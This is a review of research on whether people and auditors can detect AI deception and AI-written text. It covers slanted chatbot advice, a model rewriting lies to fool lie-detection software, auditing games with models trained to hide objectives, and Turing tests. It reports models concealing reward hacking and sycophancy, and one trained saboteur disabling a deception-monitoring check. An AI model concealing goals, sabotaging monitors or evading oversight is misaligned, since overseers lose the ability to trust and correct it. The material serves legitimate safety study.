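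Investors also had little to lose. According to the paper's payment formula, choosing the worse provider cost them less than nine pence on average, while the adviser or bank stood to gain £2.50. People might check the fees more carefully before investing their savings.

### Being persuaded and failing to detect

Greubel and colleagues measured which provider people chose, which doesn't show whether they noticed the adviser's goal. An investor could suspect a sales pitch and still find its argument about fees convincing, or reject the advice after doing the sum without wondering why the adviser had given it. The questionnaire asked how confident investors were, how much the advice had influenced them and how satisfied they were with it.

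Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that some investors sensed a problem. They rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. But people can be less satisfied with advice without suspecting the adviser, and most people rate an adviser they think is dishonest lower than 3.75.

Other contests between human and AI persuaders have the same limitation. Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which language models matched or outdid people in some settings, including *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They also cite Merkle (2025), who found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial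 professional.

These results mean that a deceptive model is more dangerous, because more people will act on what it tells them. They don't establish that its deception is harder to recognise, since an honest adviser with good arguments would win the same contests. To measure detection, researchers would have to ask people whether the persuader was misleading them, and compare their answers with those of people who had dealt with an honest persuader.

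### Disguising a lie in writing

A model can also help a human liar. Written lies contain some signs of deception, but untrained judges make little use of them. When Markowitz and Levine had four general-purpose language models judge 700 written statements and transcripts, the models were right only 54.6% of the time. Software trained on labelled examples does better. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which such software averaged 74.4% accuracy.

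Pfründer and colleagues tested whether people or a language model could more easily fool lie-detection software. They trained a program to tell true personal stories from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. Human participants and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then rewrote stories to reverse the program's classification. The rewrites had to keep the original meaning and approximate length. Participants and the model had up to ten attempts, and received the program's classification and confidence after each one.

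| | Human writers | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Made a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The model was much better than people at hiding lies, and it needed an average of 2.4 attempts to reach its best version of an invented story, compared with their 4.2. But it could hardly ever make a true story look false. It made the same kinds of changes for both goals, adding features typical of true accounts, such as perceptual detail, and using fewer words about thinking. People adjusted these features up or down depending on the goal, so they seem to have some idea of what a lie sounds like, even though they are poor at spotting lies.

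Some of the model's success came from rewriting alone. When the researchers asked it to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% when they asked it to deceive. So someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a false insurance claim might make it look more truthful without intending to.

It's unclear whether human readers would be fooled too. Earlier research suggests that people rely on valid but weak signs of lying, so a model that removes those signs should make lies harder for them to catch. But readers might react to other things. The model's version of one story, about breakfast with a niece, ended with a line about creating "lasting memories", which a person might find too polished to be sincere or recognise as machine-written. Pfründer and colleagues suggest replacing the program with human judges as a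 next step, though with human writers.

### Can the 54% serve as a benchmark?

The European news survey by Stefkovics and Gere measures detection most directly among the experiments that compare people and models, because readers judged human and AI versions of the same false stories. Whether a person or an AI wrote the story made almost no difference. Maier and colleagues asked people how manipulative their human or AI adviser had been, but neither adviser was trying to mislead them. The other studies of slanted advice had no human deceiver, so the lie-detection figures might seem like a substitute.

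People catch 47% of lies, while only 22.3% of book buyers noticed any bias when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot openly pushed a sponsored title. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that AI steering is much harder to detect, because the people judging lies had to call every statement a lie or the truth, and the book buyers were asked about bias only after shopping.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The book buyers had a d′ (ability to tell deception from honesty) of about 0.5 and a c (reluctance to accuse) of about 1.0. If the lie judges had been equally reluctant, their d′ of 0.2 would have let them catch only about 18% of lies. With the lie judges' willingness to accuse, the book buyers would have caught about 53% of the biased conversations and been right about 60% of the time. Measured by d′, people were slightly better at detecting the chatbot's promotion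 than at detecting human lies.

This calculation corrects only for how willing people are to accuse. The book buyers' d′ is a rough estimate. The buyers also judged a whole conversation, while many lie-detection experiments use short statements from strangers.

The two tasks also differ in what counts as a correct answer. A lie-detection judge decides whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Slanted advice can be entirely true, so even a perfect judge of lies might not flag it. A human salesman who praises one product and says little about the others might therefore be as hard to catch as a chatbot, and the 54% figure doesn't measure how often people would notice the slant in his advice.

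## Do experts and experienced users detect more?

Some experts and experienced users do detect more, but mainly within their own expertise. Some editors and writers who use chatbots at work can recognise AI-written articles almost perfectly. Doctors notice factual errors in medical answers, but wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead even very experienced doctors. Researchers who specialise in examining models have uncovered hidden objectives in them, using tools that ordinary users don't have.

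### Familiarity with AI writing

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Models wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of one of the published articles and at a similar length. The freelancers judged the articles in batches of 60 and explained each judgment in a paragraph.

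Five people judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. The four labelled 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which gives a d′ (sensitivity) of only about 0.1. Their confidence still averaged 4.03 out of 5. One of the four used several chatbots every day, so frequent use may not help much unless it involves writing.

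The fifth person edited AI-generated text daily and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues therefore recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. The recruits first judged five articles that at least three of the original five people had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 90% accuracy. These four and the original top scorer became the study's five "experts".

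This selection means that the experts' results on the first batch (92.7% of AI articles caught, 3.3% of human articles wrongly flagged) are partly built in. The other four batches are a fairer test, because the researchers had already chosen the experts:

| Author of the AI articles | AI articles caught (average expert) | Human articles wrongly flagged (average expert) | AI articles caught by majority vote |
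|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 30 of 30 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 29 of 30 |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 74.0% | 7.3% | 30 of 30 |

The experts' majority vote was right about 299 of the 300 articles. Its one error was judging an AI-generated article to be human-written. Individual experts' accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%.

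The study shows that some people are excellent at source identification, but it doesn't show that frequent users generally are. Six of the ten recruits failed to qualify despite having the right background, though some of them may still have been good detectors, since the five screening articles were unusually hard. Selecting people this way made sense because Russell and colleagues were looking for the upper limit of human performance, but it makes the results a poor guide to how well the average editor would do.

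#### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, and originality in 23.7%. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for quotations in which everyone speaks in the same formal way. The non-experts also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, but people make more.

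Different experts relied on different cues, which helps explain why their majority vote was so accurate. Only one expert noticed the names, although 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This expert caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model that used more informal language. The other four experts each caught at least 90% of o1-pro's articles.

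Paraphrasing the articles sentence by sentence made almost no difference to detection. For the "humanised" batch, the researchers paid the experts to list their clues, compiled these into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. The expert who trusted informal language caught none of these articles, but the others still caught at least 86.7% each. The experts were less confident, though, and gave the lowest possible confidence rating to 15.1% of their judgments in this batch.

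These results don't show whether the experts could recognise false claims. Russell and colleagues didn't study factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important cue for the annotators. An expert might notice that a quotation sounds artificial without knowing whether anyone said it. The experts also read slowly, at 8 to 12 articles an hour, and knew that their task was to find AI text. People skimming the news have less time and less reason to look for it.

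#### Other languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested whether people could tell human-written from AI-generated text in nine languages. Their 19 annotators were native speakers with experience in language technology, ranging from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Average accuracy was 87.6%, but it varied greatly with the type of text. It was 99.6% for Chinese answers on a question-and-answer site, 80.3% for Vietnamese news, and only 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it.

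Most of these tests were easier than the ones in Russell and colleagues' study, because annotators saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this helps. With a given d′, the probability of a correct answer is

Φ(d′/√2) for a pair, and at most Φ(d′/2) for a single text,

where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. An accuracy of 87.6% with pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, and to at most 79% accuracy with single texts. This is only an approximation, because the 87.6% also includes a few tests of other kinds.

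Arabic tweets were one of the exceptions. A single annotator judged them one at a time and was right 50.1% of the time overall. The annotator called about three quarters of the Gulf Arabic tweets human, and so recognised 81.3% of the human-written ones but only 28.7% of the machine-written ones. Only one person judged the texts in 16 of the study's 21 tests, so differences between languages may be differences between individuals.

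Researchers can't identify people who are good at detection just by asking about their experience. In the JudgeGPT data, people who said they were familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

### Knowledge of the subject

Specialists can compare an AI system's claims with what they already know. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that health professionals, mostly doctors, had sent to a hospital's drug information centre in Germany. Three doctors read the centre's answers and ChatGPT-3.5's side by side, without being told which was which, and said whether they had found any factual errors.

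The doctor with one year of experience found errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's answers, the one with four years in 32.9%, and the one with 23 years in 55.7%. All three found errors less often in the centre's answers.

There was no independent list of which answers were wrong, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. The most experienced doctor flagged 39 answers and the one with four years of experience flagged 23, so they disagreed about at least 16. Each of those was either an error that one doctor missed or a correct answer that the other flagged. Seeing two answers together also makes errors easier to spot, because a contradiction between them suggests that one is wrong. All three doctors co-wrote the paper. ChatGPT's errors were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to mislead.

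*But it sounded confident* describes an experiment in which 115 lay people read a chatbot's advice about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes. When the advice was accurate, between 62% and 87% agreed that it was, depending on the scenario. When the chatbot gave wrong advice about chest pain, 41.7% disagreed that it was accurate, 27.0% agreed and the rest were neutral. Participants did better in some other scenarios, where up to 76.5% rejected the wrong advice.

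Neither experiment gave doctors and lay people the same false answers, so they can't show how much medical knowledge helps. The two groups' rejection rates look similar but can't be compared. Of the lay people, 41.7% rejected a single answer about chest pain that was known to be wrong, while one of the doctors flagged 45.7% of ChatGPT's answers, and some of the flagged answers may have been right.

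#### When the AI system gives an expert the wrong answer

An experiment with images makes a clearer comparison between levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

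| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to overrule a wrong suggestion successfully. Even the very experienced ones failed to do so in over half of these cases. The figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

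Doctors may react differently to written advice. The review suggests that a chatbot's fluent, confident language may make people more likely to accept its errors, but the studies it covers did not test this. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do, and that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check. Subject knowledge probably helps partly because it makes checking easier. Merely feeling knowledgeable might not help, because in some cases deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive to people who were confident in their own knowledge.

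### Skill in examining models

Some researchers specialise in *auditing* models, which means examining them for hidden or unintended behaviour. In an *auditing game*, which tests whether audits work, one team trains a model to have a particular problem and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether human teams could find a model's hidden objective. The objective was *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and the researchers had trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found it with the help of auditing tools, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

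In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent played the same game and found the objective in 13% of its attempts. This rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The agents succeeded largely by searching the model's training data and using *interpretability* tools, which analyse the computations inside a model. Once, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further tests confirmed it. A user who got one such recommendation would have no reason to think it was odd, and couldn't inspect the model's training data or internal computations.

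#### How much can an auditor learn from conversation alone?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattery, making users emotionally attached and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

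| Agent's access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters the model's internal computations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

The last two tools used a second AI model to generate a wide range of starting points. When the agent had to generate the starting points itself, the same techniques were no better than conversation alone.

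The 35.5% probably overestimates what ordinary users could find. The agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour. It could hold many conversations, change the model's general instructions and make ten guesses. A user usually has one conversation and is trying to get something else done.

Conversation alone reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, because the models did these things in ordinary replies. It rarely revealed models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the agent find the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with one model and 14 of 16 with the other. An ordinary user could not have found it by being careful, because they would have seen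 only normal replies.

Better access didn't always help. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to problems they didn't have, which made the agent pursue false leads. The agent also misread real evidence, for example by mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm during conversations for sycophancy. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points for the models hardest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then went through training that penalised confessions.

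#### Audits that include honest models

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly accuse an honest model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included honest models in a smaller test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three versions to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two others without this training for comparison. One saboteur was asked to fix a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception, and it disabled the program's check for deception.

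An AI agent first generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results, and correctly identified which three of the five models were saboteurs. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of those three, and below 50% for each of the other two. The agent's summaries and average scores had revealed only one of the saboteurs. It had noticed incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but this was overlooked among thousands of others until the auditor read the most suspicious ones himself.

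This shows that an experienced auditor can add a lot to an automated audit, but the test was easy in one important way, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The test also had only one auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits and is an author of the paper. Someone tossing a coin for each model would have got all five right one time in 32.

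Human auditors don't always do so well. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a model fail in specified ways. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded when they worked alone and 14.2% when AI helped them, but 35 of them never succeeded either way. They were trying to cause failures, not find hidden objectives, so the results mainly show that people can spend a lot of effort probing a model and find nothing.

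Auditing games may also differ from real cases because researchers planted the behaviours through training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this training may leave traces that make a model easier to audit than one whose problems developed more gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

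### Does one kind of expertise help with another?

Medical knowledge seems to give doctors only a modest ability to recognise AI writing. In one study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals judged messages to patients. They identified 73% of GPT-3.5's messages but only 50% of those by doctors, a d′ of about 0.6. Physicians did better with answers about radiation oncology in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, identifying 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the clinicians' (a d′ of about 1.4). Russell and colleagues' experts had a d′ of about 3.3 on their first batch, but they judged much longer texts, and their results on that batch had helped qualify them as experts.

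Skill at recognising AI writing helps little with an AI adviser, because the user already knows a machine is writing. Regular chatbot use doesn't guarantee that people will notice hidden motives either. Most of the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment used AI assistants several times a week, and most missed the promotion. Only half of the regular users Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised excessive flattery.

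Subject knowledge should help more with detecting slant. A bookseller who had read all five recommended books could tell that the chatbot had described four of them unfairly, but not whether it was promoting the fifth or had misjudged the others. The bookseller could find out by asking for recommendations many times and checking whether the chatbot kept favouring the same publisher, which is closer to what auditors do.

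Auditors can also learn something from a single conversation, as the trained annotators in *The Hidden Puppet Master* did, but only if the model pursues its hidden objective in that conversation. If the model does this only with certain people or on certain topics, an auditor who sees one ordinary conversation has no more evidence of the objective than the user does.

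## Has AI-written text become harder to recognise as models improved?

AI-written text clearly became harder to recognise up to about 2020. Most readers could tell the output of small early models from human writing, but they could hardly do so with the largest version of GPT-3. Since then, untrained readers have usually scored so close to chance that the standard tests can barely measure any further increase in difficulty. In conversation, whether people take a model for a human now depends at least as much on the instructions it receives as on which model it is.

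### GPT-2 and the credibility of news

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, because it feared misuse of the larger ones. The versions differed in their number of *parameters*, the values adjusted during training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes an experiment by Kreps and McCain on three of these versions. Each version generated 300 continuations of the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was.

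On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 1.5-billion version 6.91. The last increase was small and not statistically significant.

These scores measure how credible readers found the stories, not whether they could tell that a program wrote them. In their comments, some readers suspected "fake news", but none said that the story had no human author. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. In 2019, many people may not have known that a program could write a news story.

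### GPT-3 and eight sizes of model

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers asked readers whether a person or a model had written an article. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, write an article for each. They gave each model the same three news articles as examples. The models' articles averaged 200 words, compared with 215 for the human originals.

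About 80 Americans per model took a quiz in which they saw either the human article or the model's version under each headline. They chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know". To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers also tested a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, was given no example articles and was set to produce more random text.

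| Model | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3 Small | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3 Large | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3 XL | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3 13B | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 175B | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

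The fall from 76% to 52% is the best measure of the effect of model size. The control model's 86% is a less suitable starting point because that model was also given no examples and produced more random text. Scores clearly fell overall as models grew, although readers did better with Large than with the smaller Medium. Readers spent longer on the larger models' articles, so carelessness doesn't explain the lower scores.

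To test whether longer AI-written articles were easier to recognise, the researchers repeated the quiz with 12 Reuters stories and versions by the largest model that averaged about 500 words. Readers' accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the control model's articles.

### Two further tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Other researchers found a similar drop in accuracy from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators identified text by GPT-2 XL with at most 62% accuracy, and did no better than chance with GPT-3. Training raised their accuracy on GPT-3 only to around 55%. These figures come from the summary of that study in *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023).

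Dugan and colleagues turned detection into a game for students on an artificial intelligence course. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person had written the opening, and most passages switched to a model's text at some point. Players earned five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

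Over 21,646 rounds, players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They scored significantly higher when the smallest GPT-2 had continued a story than when GPT-2 XL had. Model size affected scores more than anything else the researchers varied, including how randomly the model chose its words.

In a second series of rounds, players' scores did not differ significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL, although GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the game is not sensitive enough to distinguish strong models, because players never see a whole passage at once. Scores in these rounds were also low for both models. Players averaged between 1.4 and 2.1 points on GPT-2 XL's passages, not far above the 1.31 points that guessing earned in the main experiment.

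### The floor at 50%

If a model's text has exactly the same features as human text, readers can only guess, and their average accuracy will be 50%. A measure that stops falling at such a limit, even if the thing it measures keeps changing, has a *floor effect*. Readers' accuracy on text from the largest GPT-3 was 52%, only two percentage points above the floor.

Differences this close to the floor are also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 150 independent judgments per model if readers' true accuracy is 76% with one model and 61% with the other. They need about 39,000 per model if it is 52% with one and 51% with the other. A finding of "no significant difference" between two recent models is therefore often weak evidence that neither writes more like a person than the other.

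Perfect imitation would reduce accuracy only to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall below that only if misleading cues cause readers to mistake the machine for the human more than half the time.

Ordinary readers score so close to the floor that their accuracy has little room to fall as models improve. The editors and writers whom Russell and colleagues selected for their skill scored far above it, and they caught fewer articles by o1-pro than by GPT-4o.

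### Thirteen models in order of release

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 models released between February 2019 and April 2024. The models wrote social media profiles, posts and replies, and the openings of fake news articles. The stories claimed, for example, that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds or that the date of a local election had changed. Each of 2,340 people in the United Kingdom saw texts by one model mixed with an equal number by humans, and labelled every text as human or AI.

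The researchers call the share of a model's texts that people labelled human its *humanness*. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and Google's T5, scored lowest. Two of the newest scored highest, Meta's Llama 3 at 62% and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Across all 13 models, age and humanness had a correlation of −0.82, so newer models generally seemed more human.

Most of this trend comes from the difference between the earliest models and all later ones. Among the nine models released from November 2022 onwards, the correlation between a model's age and its published odds of a "human" label is about −0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 did better than GPT-4, which came out four months later.

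Some of the exceptions have little to do with writing ability. Llama 2 and Google's Gemma sometimes refused to write the disinformation, and the researchers showed participants the refusals, which were easy to recognise as AI. Without the refusals, both models would have been among the most human-seeming.

The procedure may also have put the newer models at a disadvantage. Most of them wrote 15 variations of a text in one go, while four older models that couldn't follow this instruction wrote each text separately. Participants saw all 15 texts and were more likely to recognise models that repeated themselves. Someone who sees a single post online can't use repetition as a cue.

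The more often participants judged a model's texts to be human, the less often they judged the human-written texts to be human (a correlation of −0.92), probably because they expected about half of the texts to be AI-written.

### Turing tests

In a conversation, people can probe for signs of a machine. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran a series of these tests with successive OpenAI models, giving judges up to five minutes per conversation.

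In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), visitors to a public website talked to either one person or one model. They repeated this with 500 paid participants in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a model at the same time and had to pick the human, as Turing had proposed.

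Each row of the table compares two models given the same instructions, or *prompt*. The percentages show how often judges decided the model was the human, with the number of conversations in brackets.

| Test | Prompt | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Victor" | GPT-3.5: 5% (21) | GPT-4: 17% (35) |
| 2023 | "Juliet" | GPT-3.5: 14% (21) | GPT-4: 24% (68) |
| 2023 | "November" | GPT-3.5: 20% (79) | GPT-4: 31% (446) |
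| 2023 | "Dragon" | GPT-3.5: 14% (28) | GPT-4: 50% (855) |
| 2024 | Adapted from "Dragon" | GPT-3.5: 50% (about 100) | GPT-4: 54% (about 100) |
| 2025 | Minimal instructions | GPT-4o: 21% (125) | GPT-4.5: 36% (141) |

The later model did better in every row, but the size of its lead varies a lot. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was 36 percentage points with "Dragon" in 2023, but with nearly the same prompt a year later it was only 4 points and not statistically significant. The judges had hardly changed on average. In both years they took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22% of the time, and real people about two thirds of the time. However, the 2024 test used a newer version of GPT-3.5. The 2023 figure is also based on only 28 conversations, partly because the website stopped offering models that were doing badly.

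#### The effect of the prompt

Changing the prompt mattered more than most changes of model. GPT-4's success rate in 2023 ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. The "Dragon" prompt, which reached 50%, told it to be a sassy young person who types in lowercase, makes spelling mistakes and is bad at maths. Making the model's word choice less random reduced this prompt's success rate to 30%.

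The effect was just as large in 2025. When researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, about twice as often as with minimal instructions. The same persona raised Llama 3.1's rate from 38% to 56%. GPT-4o was given only the minimal instructions, so comparing its 21% with GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't measure progress between the two models.

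#### What does a pass mean?

In the tests with a single partner, judges may be doing better than guessing even when the success rate is 50%. In 2024, judges called GPT-4 a machine in 46% of conversations and called real people machines in 33%. The difference was statistically significant but small (d′ of about 0.3), so judges had only a very slight ability to recognise GPT-4.

In 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the model from a person would have picked each half the time, so these judges did notice a difference, but they took it as a sign that the model was the human.

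Misleading cues can produce such a result. According to *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), people who judged short self-descriptions relied on features such as first-person pronouns and words about family, which were equally common in human and AI texts. In three further experiments, the researchers used these false assumptions to make AI text that readers found "more human than human". They conclude that text that seems more human doesn't necessarily come from a more intelligent machine. A persona that makes typing errors may work the same way, since judges in all of Jones and Bergen's tests relied heavily on linguistic style.

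The most accurate judges in 2025 used less common methods, such as saying something bizarre or telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions. More time might also have helped. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites an experiment with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. That experiment used different instructions and an older model than GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra time.

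### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on other kinds of text has mostly found low accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Only 2 of the 24 results for text were reliably above chance. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of stories 66% of the time. The other came from a study in which 21 women chatted with a partner. Accuracy was 85% when participants knew beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot, and 52% when they didn't.

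A result that is "not reliably above chance" can still be well above chance. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of people who judged the texts, regardless of how many texts each person judged. With this method, two people who get every answer right have an interval from 34% to 100%, so their result counts as not reliably above chance. This happened to two expert poets who recognised an AI poem, and to two assessors of university applications who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

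The larger studies give a better idea of what ordinary readers can do. In one, 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews with 53.2% accuracy. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Most people in these studies seem to have had little or no ability to recognise AI text, but the review can't show whether that ability is shrinking, because Ramos didn't compare models and the studies differ in their texts, readers and questions. He also screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 search results from a single database.

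Several comparisons also found little difference between models. These include the 2024 Turing test and JudgeGPT, where source ratings for six models all lay close to the midpoint of the scale. A floor effect, in which detection is already too close to chance to fall much further, would produce this pattern whether or not newer models write more like people, so these results are not evidence that progress has stopped.

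### What else changed along with the models

These experiments differ in much more than the model, so putting them in chronological order would be a poor way to measure progress. Besides the prompt and the time available, at least four other things affect how often people recognise AI text.

One factor is how researchers choose the texts. Before their experiment with 300 automatically cleaned stories per model, Kreps and McCain ran another in which they picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories. Readers found the selected stories by the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions of GPT-2 about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. Solaiman and colleagues note that picking the best stories partly hid the differences between versions, because weaker models differ from stronger ones mainly in how often they fail. A careful propagandist can also pick the best outputs, so selected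 texts realistically represent that kind of propaganda, but not automated spam.

A longer text contains more places where a model might contradict itself, and earlier research found that people recognise machine text more easily when they see more of it. The extra length helped little with the longer, 500-word GPT-3 articles, perhaps because they still contained few obvious mistakes.

Models have also acquired a recognisable style. GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020 were trained only to continue text. Later chatbots went through *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and to answer in ways people approve of. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may make a model's answers too uniform. This uniformity could explain why GPT-4 did worse than an older GPT-3.5 in their experiment, and why GPT-4.5 did much better in the Turing test when it was given a persona to hide its usual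 style. A more capable model can be easier to recognise by default, even if it could pass for human when asked to.

Readers can also learn what to look for. In the 2023 Turing test, GPT-4 with the "November" prompt fooled 43% of people playing their first game but only 31% of players overall, and accuracy rose as people played more games. In the game by Dugan and colleagues, students who got a guide to typical errors and extra course credit for high scores improved with practice, while those who got neither did not. The public has had years of practice since ChatGPT appeared, and some frequent users can now recognise AI articles almost perfectly. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while models improve, if readers improve at the same rate.

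#### Comparisons that change only the model

The GPT-3 quiz comes closest to isolating the model's effect. The eight versions of GPT-3 generated articles from the same headlines and examples, and the researchers didn't pick the best ones. The boundary game's comparison of the smallest and largest GPT-2 is similarly well controlled, though it covers only stories. In both, text from larger models was harder to recognise as AI-written.

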